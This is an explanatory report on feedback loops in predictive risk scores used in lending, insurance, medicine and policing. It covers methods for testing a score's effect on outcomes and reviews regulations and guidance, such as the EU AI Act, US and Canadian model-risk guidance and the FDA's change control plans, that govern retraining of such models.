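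Past records can't reveal the score's effect on outcomes when the features completely determine the score. Suppose x summarises a borrower's features, the default rate is 0.8x + 0.2 × score, and the score always equals x. The records then show a default rate of x, which fits the true formula but would fit equally well if only the features or only the score mattered. Cutting the score by ten points would lower the default rate by two points under the true formula, by ten points under the score-only formula, and not at all under the features-only formula. In simulations based on census data, adding the score in this situation gave worse predictions for a new model than leaving it out.

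Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the method works under any of three conditions:

- The score contains some randomness, such as noise added for privacy. In their simulations, a small amount was enough.
- The score comes in steps, such as risk bands, so people with nearly identical features receive different scores.
- The scoring model is more complex than the true relation between features and outcomes, so the score has bends that the features alone would not produce.

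Without randomness, the method also requires that the effects of the features and the score add together. The condition about complexity is the hardest to rely on. If default risk really rises steeply above some level of debt, and the score does too, the second model may attribute the whole steep rise to the score.

The method covers only the outcome effect. It assumes that the mix of applicants stays the same and that one person's score doesn't affect another's outcome. Storing the score takes little effort, but most public data sets lack it, which makes feedback hard for outsiders to study.

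### Staggered rollout

Strategic responses spread through a whole market, so measuring them requires comparing markets. An institution can introduce a model in some markets before others, choosing the order at random. Suppose a lender has 20 branches in separate towns and gives ten of them a new model two years before the rest. The difference between the two sets includes the outcome effect, strategic responses, and entry and exit, while a national recession affects both sets.

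The precision depends mainly on the number of towns. If local conditions typically move a branch's default rate by two percentage points, the standard error of the difference is 2 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 0.9 points, however many loans each branch makes. The lender would have an 80% chance of finding an effect of 2.5 points and would probably miss an effect of one point.

The comparison assumes that applicants don't travel between towns. The lender must also keep each set of branches on its own model and training data, which the Los Angeles patrol trial did not do. Staggered rollout misses responses that take longer than two years, and it does not correct for selective observation because every branch still refuses some applicants.

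The places that adopt a model first should be typical of the rest. In an example from Rodemann and colleagues, an employment service could try its model only in Bavaria, or in randomly selected job centres. Random selection removes regional differences but not the effect of scale, since training places may run out when every centre uses the model. Rodemann and colleagues measure the share of people in a pilot whose data changed because of the predictions, and use it to estimate the share in the wider population. This share is easier to measure for a navigation app, which can record drivers changing route, than for a lender, which can't tell which borrowers would have repaid without the prediction.

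### Detectors of model-caused drift

Gower-Winter and colleagues built a detector meant to detect feedback but not other drift. It sorts cases into groups by one feature, such as income, and gives each group a fixed prediction regardless of true risk. After every 1,000 cases or so, it swaps the predictions. If approving people in one income band attracts more people like them, that band grows while its prediction is "approve" and stops growing after the swap. Drift from other causes is unlikely to keep changing whenever the predictions are swapped.

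In simulations without feedback, the detector raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs, although its statistical test was set to allow 1%. When feedback was self-defeating, it found the feedback in half the runs at one strength and in all of them at ten times that strength. It did worse when sudden outside changes came more often than the swaps. It also did worse when an ordinary model handled some of the cases and pushed the population towards a stable state, because a settled population no longer changes. An institution would therefore have to run the detector early, before the population settles.

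The detector worked almost perfectly on loan records with artificially added feedback. It failed on credit card records, where only 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent. All the tests involved feedback that changes how common each kind of case is, so they don't show whether the detector would find an outcome effect. The detector's main drawback for a lender is that it requires deliberately wrong decisions. A holdout usually provides clearer evidence with less harm to the people involved.

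### Confidence intervals under feedback

Gao and colleagues derive how much of one model's chance error carries over to the next. If the model has one parameter and each retraining passes on a fraction b of any error, then

variance this round = b² × variance last round + variance from this round's sample

After many rounds, the variance levels off at 1/(1 − b²) times the variance from a single sample. At b = 0.2 it is only 4% larger, so an ordinary confidence interval is nearly right. At b = 0.8 it is 2.8 times as large, and an ordinary 95% interval would contain the true value only about 76% of the time.

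Their simulations fit this pattern. In a simulated loan market, higher interest rates drove away low-risk borrowers, and the lender saw 2,000 new records each round. Once the lender had retrained enough times, ordinary intervals did about as well as the corrected ones when feedback was mild, but not when it was stronger.

When the lender doesn't know how customers respond to the model, computing the corrected intervals requires deploying slightly altered models, one for each parameter, and comparing the data they produce. Smaller alterations disturb customers less, but their effects are harder to distinguish from chance. The interval for the stable model assumes that sensitivity is low enough for retraining to converge, so it can't be used to test for convergence.

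*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, by Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), gives confidence intervals for both the stable and the optimal model. In simulations with 10,000 records a round, the intervals for the stable model contained the true value close to 95% of the time at sensitivities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2. Sensitivity equals b in that example, so ordinary intervals would have done almost as well. To estimate the optimal model, the lender deploys randomly chosen models and fits an assumed formula for how people respond. These intervals also reached 95% coverage, even when the formula was wrong. In that case, however, they covered the model that is best according to the formula, which may differ from the one that is actually best.

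A lender can often learn what it needs to know before retraining from a simpler experiment. Suppose it prices 1,000 randomly chosen borrowers as if their score were 8% and another 1,000 as if it were 12%, then divides the difference in default rates by four percentage points to estimate b. If the true b is 0.2, a typical 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.86. The lender can't say whether its scores affect defaults, but it has good evidence that b is below 1, which means retraining will settle. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, it would need about 22,000 borrowers in each group. Showing that a score does no harm is therefore much harder than showing that retraining will settle.

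### When a refusal or a missed treatment does harm

Holdouts are easy to defend when nobody knows whether acting on the score helps, but harder to defend when patients lose care that probably works. In the readmission example, the 294 holdout patients would have about 29 more readmissions than if they had received the extra care. Fybish and Susnjak consider such harm a serious objection to holdouts, especially in medicine.

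Not using a holdout can also harm people. If retraining led the hospital to withdraw extra care from 3,000 such patients, about 300 more would return. This is a strong reason to run some kind of test, but it does not settle whether the hospital may impose the risk on patients who haven't agreed to it. A holdout too small to detect the effect is the worst choice, because it exposes patients to harm and the hospital learns almost nothing.

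Several designs avoid taking anything away:

- **Randomise only improvements**, as the South African lender did with its interest rates. A hospital could likewise offer extra care to some patients just below its cutoff.
- **Use a lottery when places are short.** If 500 patients qualify for 300 places, drawing lots creates a comparison group without reducing anyone's total chance of care.
- **Compare people on either side of a cutoff**, as researchers did with Wisconsin's dropout scores, if enough people are close to it.

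Accepting applicants who would normally be refused gives them the loans they asked for, but the 75 who default may have debts and damaged credit records afterwards. The lender could offer smaller loans or agree not to pursue the debts, though either would change the default rate it is trying to measure. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say regulation prevents lenders from assigning interest rates at random, but the South African and Chinese experiments show that this depends on the country.

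Fybish and Susnjak also describe monitoring methods that avoid randomisation by tracking a model's performance within particular groups of patients. These methods rely on strong assumptions about what causes what, which an institution can't fully check using the same records.

### Matching safeguards to strength and impact

Few institutions can run every test on every model. Fybish and Susnjak propose rating feedback as low, medium or high on two scales, strength and impact. Strength is how far using the model changes later data, and impact is how much those changes matter. A hurricane forecast can save many lives, but it has little impact in this sense because it doesn't change the hurricane's path.

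| Strength | Impact | Proposed response | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low or medium | Monitor for outside drift | Earthquake aftershocks, shop stock |
| Medium or high | Low | Automatic retraining or optimisation | Music recommendations, game characters |
| Any | High | Human governance and redesign, no unsupervised retraining | Credit scores, bail decisions |

These three zones do not cover feedback of medium impact and medium or high strength, such as taxi apps' surge pricing, although Fybish and Susnjak suggest methods for individual examples of it. They acknowledge that the ratings are subjective. They rate credit scoring as high in strength because a score can cause the default it predicts, but the interest rate had little clear effect on default in the South African experiment.

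Their shop example shows how a rating can miss a feedback channel. They rate the feedback from stock forecasting as weak because outside forces drive demand. But a shop records sales, not demand, and it can't sell more than it stocks. If it forecasts 50 sales, stocks 50 items and sells out, its records show 50 whether customers wanted 50 or 80. Because of this selective observation, automatic retraining could keep the forecast too low.

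The matrix is a sensible way to decide how much testing a model needs, but it can't replace the tests. Its best feature is that it calls for human control whenever impact is high, regardless of strength, because strength is harder than impact to judge without an experiment.

### What to test before automatic retraining

An operator should begin with the steps that are cheap or take longest to produce results:

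1. Log every case from the first day, including the features, the score, the model version, the decision, its probability and any override by staff. Nobody can reliably reconstruct these later.
2. Decide how large an effect would matter, and calculate whether the available cases could reveal it. If they could not, staff should keep approving each new version themselves.
3. Start accepting a few refused cases at random, where this is safe. A one-year loan takes a year to produce an outcome, so this should run alongside the later steps.
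4. Measure the outcome effect with small random changes to decisions, or with a comparison at the cutoff if randomisation would do harm.
5. Introduce the model in stages and keep it fixed long enough for people to learn what it rewards. This can reveal strategic responses and departures that the individual tests miss.
6. Retrain once by hand and check the result against the estimate of b. If b is 0.2 and a group's score rises by five points, its default rate should rise by about one point. A rise of three points would suggest outside drift or a channel that the earlier tests missed.
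7. Automate retraining only if the whole confidence interval for b lies well between −1 and 1 and the tests have found no serious harm. Keep a small holdout or random-acceptance group running, and have the system stop for human review if scores move further than the estimate of b would explain.

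## Rules for models that learn from their own effects

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act is one of the few legal provisions that mention feedback loops by name. It applies to high-risk AI systems, the Act's term for systems that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must remove the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", or reduce it as far as possible, and take suitable measures to address any such loops.

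This rule is binding and backed by fines, although it doesn't apply yet. It is also unclear whether the rule covers a lender that retrains its model every January. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes continued learning as a system "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A lender whose staff refit the model, then test and install each new version, could argue that its system doesn't keep learning, even though each version learns from the effects of the last.

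It is also unclear whether such a score should be called "biased". In the earlier loan example, higher interest raises the default rate in one band from 10% to 14%, and the retrained score of 14% matches the records. If bias means a systematic gap between scores and outcomes, this score has none, although it helped cause the defaults it predicts. If it means unfair treatment of a group, the answer depends on who is in the band.

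Deman (2026) counts feedback loops and automation bias (people's tendency to trust a computer too readily) among the problems that arise when a system is in use. Developers can't measure such problems directly before release, so they have to predict them or keep testing afterwards.

### Which scores the Act covers

The Act lists the high-risk uses. The European Commission has published examples of uses that the list does and does not cover, including some on its *Essential Services* and *Law Enforcement* pages.

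| Use of a score | Status under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Deciding on consumer loans and mortgages | High-risk |
| Pricing life and health insurance for individuals | High-risk |
| Pricing home, flood or car insurance | Not listed |
| Monitoring a bank's exposure after it has made a loan | Outside the list |
| Handling health insurance claims | Outside the list |
| Predicting whether someone will become a crime victim | High-risk |
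| Predicting whether a detained or convicted person will reoffend | High-risk |
| Predicting that a person will offend solely from profiling or personality traits | Banned |
| Predicting where burglaries will happen | Outside the list |

On this reading, Article 15(4) doesn't cover place-based crime forecasts, the standard example of runaway feedback. A police force wouldn't breach the clause by retraining a neighbourhood forecast on crimes its own patrols discovered, though discrimination and data protection laws would still apply. Chicago's list of people at risk of being killed would probably count as high-risk, because it scored individuals.

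A less obvious gap is that the rules class a health insurer's pricing model as high-risk, but not the claims system that can distort its training data. The insurer trains the pricing model on the claims it has paid. If the claims system wrongly rejects a tenth of the valid claims from one group of customers, the pricing model underestimates the cost of that group's valid claims by 10%, and the insurer cuts the group's premiums to attract more of them.

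These examples are not law. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), issued on 19 May, note that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *EU AI Regulation Decoded* (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

### When the duties begin

The ban on predicting crime solely from profiling has applied since February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to apply to most listed uses from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national assessment bodies were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices.

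A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from the duties unless its design later changes significantly. Suppose a lender starts using a credit score in early 2027 and refits the same formula to new data every year. The lender could argue that the design never changes, and if a court agreed, the feedback loop could continue outside the Act indefinitely. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

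The 2026 amendments also allow more institutions to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias, especially where a system's outputs affect its later inputs. They don't require those institutions to look for bias. An institution must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or sooner if the retention period ends. This protects privacy but makes feedback harder to track. A lender that corrected a gap between ethnic groups in 2028 would need to collect the data again to find out whether retraining had reopened the gap by 2031.

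### Guidance for banks and insurers

In April 2026 American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the regulators, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

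Under the new guidance, banks should compare a model's outputs with real outcomes and consider recalibrating or rebuilding a model that performs worse than expected. If 14% of borrowers default in a band the model scored at 10%, the comparison would reveal the gap. But recalibration would raise the score to 14% without showing whether the loan's price had caused the extra defaults. The guidance lists changes in products, clients and market conditions as reasons to monitor a model. A bank could follow all of this and still attribute every change to causes outside the model.

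The guidance is more useful where it covers models that share data or depend on each other. A bank that followed this part might notice that its pricing model had altered the records used to build its collections model. The guidance also recommends review by independent experts with enough authority to force changes, and these experts could ask for a holdout.

Guideline E-23, from Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, covers both lenders and insurers. OSFI published it in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It sets expectations for managing models, including machine-learning models, throughout their use. It is broader than the American guidance, but it also relies on validation and monitoring, which reveal a model's effect on outcomes only if someone sets up a comparison.

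For European insurers, the main guidance on AI outside the AI Act's high-risk category is a 2025 opinion from EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, so the opinion matters most for products such as home and car insurance. EIOPA (2025) addressed it to national supervisors, and it interprets existing insurance law without adding new rules, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA publishes opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025). *EIOPA Consults on Its Opinion on Artificial Intelligence Governance and Risk Management* (2025) summarises the consultation draft's principles of fairness, data governance, record-keeping, explanation and clear staff roles. Good records would help an insurer study feedback, but an insurer that can explain every premium may still not know which customers left because of its prices.

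In the United States, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023, and each state decides whether to issue it. The bulletin calls for a written programme to govern AI and for testing that includes checks for model drift. It defines drift as a decline in performance caused by changes in the data, which covers feedback but doesn't separate it from other causes. The NAIC has also been developing an evaluation tool, a set of questions state examiners can ask insurers about their AI systems.

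Colorado goes further than the NAIC's bulletin on discrimination, with binding laws. A 2021 law bars insurers from using outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and other protected characteristics. The state first wrote governance rules for life insurers and later extended them to private car and health insurance. Colorado's general AI law of 2024, which legislators postponed in 2025 before it took effect, also focused mainly on discrimination. However, testing for differences between groups does not show whether a score changed anyone's behaviour or costs.

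### People who leave or are refused

Each of the four channels calls for different evidence, and existing rules mostly produce only part of it.

| Channel | Evidence needed | Nearest evidence existing rules produce | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome effect | Outcomes for similar people who were treated differently | Comparisons of scores with outcomes | A comparison group |
| Strategic response | Changes in files, and in the true risk behind them | Monitoring for changes in clients and data | Whether applicants became safer or only looked safer |
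| Entry and exit | Who left and what they would have cost | Counts of cancelled and unrenewed policies | Their later claims |
| Selective observation | Outcomes for some refused applicants | Reports of refused mortgage applications | Whether those people would have repaid |

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires American mortgage lenders to report the applications they refuse as well as the loans they make. State insurance regulators collect counts of cancelled and unrenewed policies. These reports give regulators some information about the people missing from a model's training data, but they don't include the outcomes that retraining would need.

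A fairness test can also miss the problem if it uses only completed loans. Suppose a lender accepts half the applicants from one group and a tenth of those from another, and 10% of the borrowers in each group default. Its scores look equally accurate for both groups. But the refused applicants might have defaulted at a rate of 40% in the first group and 12% in the second. The gap in acceptance rates is a good reason to investigate, but only outcomes for some refused applicants, from this lender or another, could show how many good customers the lender was turning away.

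Article 15(4) could require such evidence, because a developer can hardly reduce a feedback loop as far as possible without knowing how strong it is. But the clause doesn't define what counts as proof, so much will depend on the delayed technical standards. If the standards allow a stable error rate as evidence that a loop is under control, a score that causes the defaults it predicts could comply.

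### Changes agreed in advance

A full legal review of every retrained model would discourage useful updates, but allowing any update without review would make the original approval almost meaningless. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with this through predetermined change control plans. In 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve these plans, and in December 2024 the agency issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled medical devices.

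The maker submits the plan together with the device. It contains three parts:

- **A description of the changes**, such as retraining on data from new hospitals.
- **A protocol** for collecting data, retraining, testing the new version and releasing it, with the results it must achieve.
- **An impact assessment** of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might interact.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release versions that meet the plan's terms without a new application. A change outside the plan needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The guidance is not binding, but the exemption covers only changes included in the authorised plan.

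The earlier radiotherapy example shows why the choice of test data matters. Suppose a plan lets the maker release a retrained model if its squared error is no higher than the current model's. The current model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. After doctors stop treating these patients, the model is retrained and predicts 20%.

| Test data | Error of current model | Error of retrained model | Result |
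|---|---|---|---|
| Latest records, fast tumours untreated | 0.22 | 0.20 | Release |
| Records from before the model, everyone treated | 0.24 | 0.26 | Stop |

The retrained model passes a test on the latest records but fails one on older records, because it attributes the effect of withholding treatment to the tumours themselves. A plan could therefore require both tests and send the new version to human reviewers when the results differ. A difference wouldn't prove that the model had influenced its own training data, because treatments and patients also change for other reasons, and the old records become less relevant every year. A small randomised comparison would provide better evidence where it is ethical.

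The impact assessment is a natural place to discuss feedback. The model's maker could state which treatments the model's predictions might change, how those treatments would alter later records, and what result would lead the maker to stop retraining the model.

The AI Act has a similar arrangement. Under Article 43(4), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning, changes don't count as substantial if the developer specified them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documents. The main difference is that the FDA reviews a device maker's plan before authorising it, while the developer of a credit score assesses its own system under the AI Act. A lender could therefore approve its own plan for retraining, and an authority might examine it only after something went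 wrong.

### How much automatic retraining to allow

The case for stricter control is strongest when outcomes arrive slowly or when a model's errors make the evidence of those errors hard to observe. A lender that refits its model every month could release a dozen versions before the first one-year loans were due. If defaults then rose, the lender would have trouble telling which version was responsible. Keeping each version in use for longer gives people time to respond and makes later comparisons clearer.

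Freezing a model doesn't remove its effects, though. The radiotherapy centre would keep withholding treatment based on the original model, and applicants would keep learning how to satisfy a frozen credit score. A freeze can stop retraining from making a feedback loop worse, but the institution may also need to change the decisions it bases on the model.

Human approval has a similar weakness, because a reviewer who sees only that the retrained radiotherapy model has a lower error will approve it. The reviewer could decide much better with the original predictions, holdout results and a list of the people whose treatment would change. Approving every version is also impractical for the coding tool, which can release a new one every five hours. In such cases, people can approve the rules for updating and intervene when a result falls outside them.

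Capping the size of each update can reduce swings in the score, and moving the score only part of the way to the newly fitted value can end them. In the earlier hospital example, each point of score removes 1.5 points of risk, so retraining alternates between scores of 0 and 50%. If the hospital allows changes of at most 15 points, the score ends up alternating between 12.5% and 27.5%. If it instead moves the score halfway to the newly fitted value each time, the scores run 0, 25%, 18.8% and 20.3%, and settle at 20%, which is accurate.

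Neither kind of limit stops the score from rising when self-reinforcing feedback is strong. In the earlier insurance example, where the signal is £200 and the feedback strength is 1.5, the score passes £1,000 at the fourth retraining. With a cap of £100 per update, it takes ten retrainings to reach £1,000 and then keeps rising. Moving only part of the way to each new fit also slows the rise without stopping it. The delay helps if somebody uses it to find the cause and change the pricing, but otherwise the insurer reaches the same prices later.

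Updating slowly also prolongs errors when underlying conditions change. Suppose a lasting recession raises a lender's underlying default rate from 8% to 12%, with a feedback strength of 0.2. The stable score rises from 10% to 15%. Ordinary yearly retraining brings the score to 14.8% after two rounds, but with a limit of one point a year, it takes five years to reach 15%. The lender would underestimate defaults throughout that time and might make loans that many borrowers couldn't repay. Hospitals face the same problem when a new disease or record system makes an old model inaccurate.

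Holdouts and random acceptance cost money too, and a lender that pays for them may lose business to one that doesn't. The earlier test of 300 refused applicants cost $300,000 in defaults. A supervisor could reduce the cost to each lender by organising a shared test. If 20 similar lenders each accepted 15 refused applicants, each would expect to lose about $15,000, and together they would have the same 300 outcomes. The combined result would be less useful if the lenders refused very different people, and smaller lenders might need help to run the test properly. Still, this seems a better use of regulation than requiring every lender to run a test too small to be informative.

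How tightly an institution should control model updates depends on what a wrong update would do and whether the institution would find out. A shop that overestimates demand for umbrellas will soon see unsold umbrellas, so it can safely let its model correct itself. A lender's wrong refusals don't correct themselves this way. Automatic updates that lead to more refusals therefore deserve closer review than updates that only change a forecast, even if both change the average score by the same amount.

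### Documents that describe the feedback

Any of these controls works better if an institution records how it expects its model to affect people. Gilbert and colleagues propose "Reward Reports", documents that developers would keep updating while a system is in use. Each report would list the kinds of feedback the designers considered, the measures of success they chose or rejected, and their reasons. It would also set out when the designers must revise it, such as after an unexpected result or a change in the setting where people use the system.

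The proposed Reward Reports would build on model cards and datasheets, which describe a model and its training data, by adding the system's goal and how its actions affect what it learns next. Gilbert and colleagues designed the reports for reinforcement learning but also want authorities to use them for other AI systems, and they recommend making them part of outside oversight where safety is at stake. They argue that choices about a system's goal need review before deployment, because testing its outputs afterwards may come too late.

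They want designers to explain choices such as the horizon, which is how far ahead the system counts results. This matters for risk scores because counting later errors can reward a system for steering people. They also ask designers to consider what information the system leaves out and how it will interact with other systems. A lender, for example, would record that outcomes are missing for refused applicants and that rivals may retrain at the same time.

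A useful report for the lender would make claims specific enough to prove wrong. Before a price rise, the lender might predict that 2% of low-risk borrowers will leave, that repayment will not change among those who stay, and that the feedback strength will be between 0.1 and 0.3. The report would also name the test for each claim and the result that would stop automatic retraining. If 10% of low-risk borrowers then left, an auditor could see that the lender had misunderstood its market, even if the retrained model fitted the remaining borrowers perfectly.

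Gilbert and colleagues want outsiders to be able to audit these reports and challenge them in court. That could make companies more careful, but it also gives them a reason to write vaguely, because a clear warning about feedback could become evidence that they knew of a danger and ignored it. A supervisor could weaken that incentive by requiring numerical predictions and treating a missing prediction as a failure in itself.
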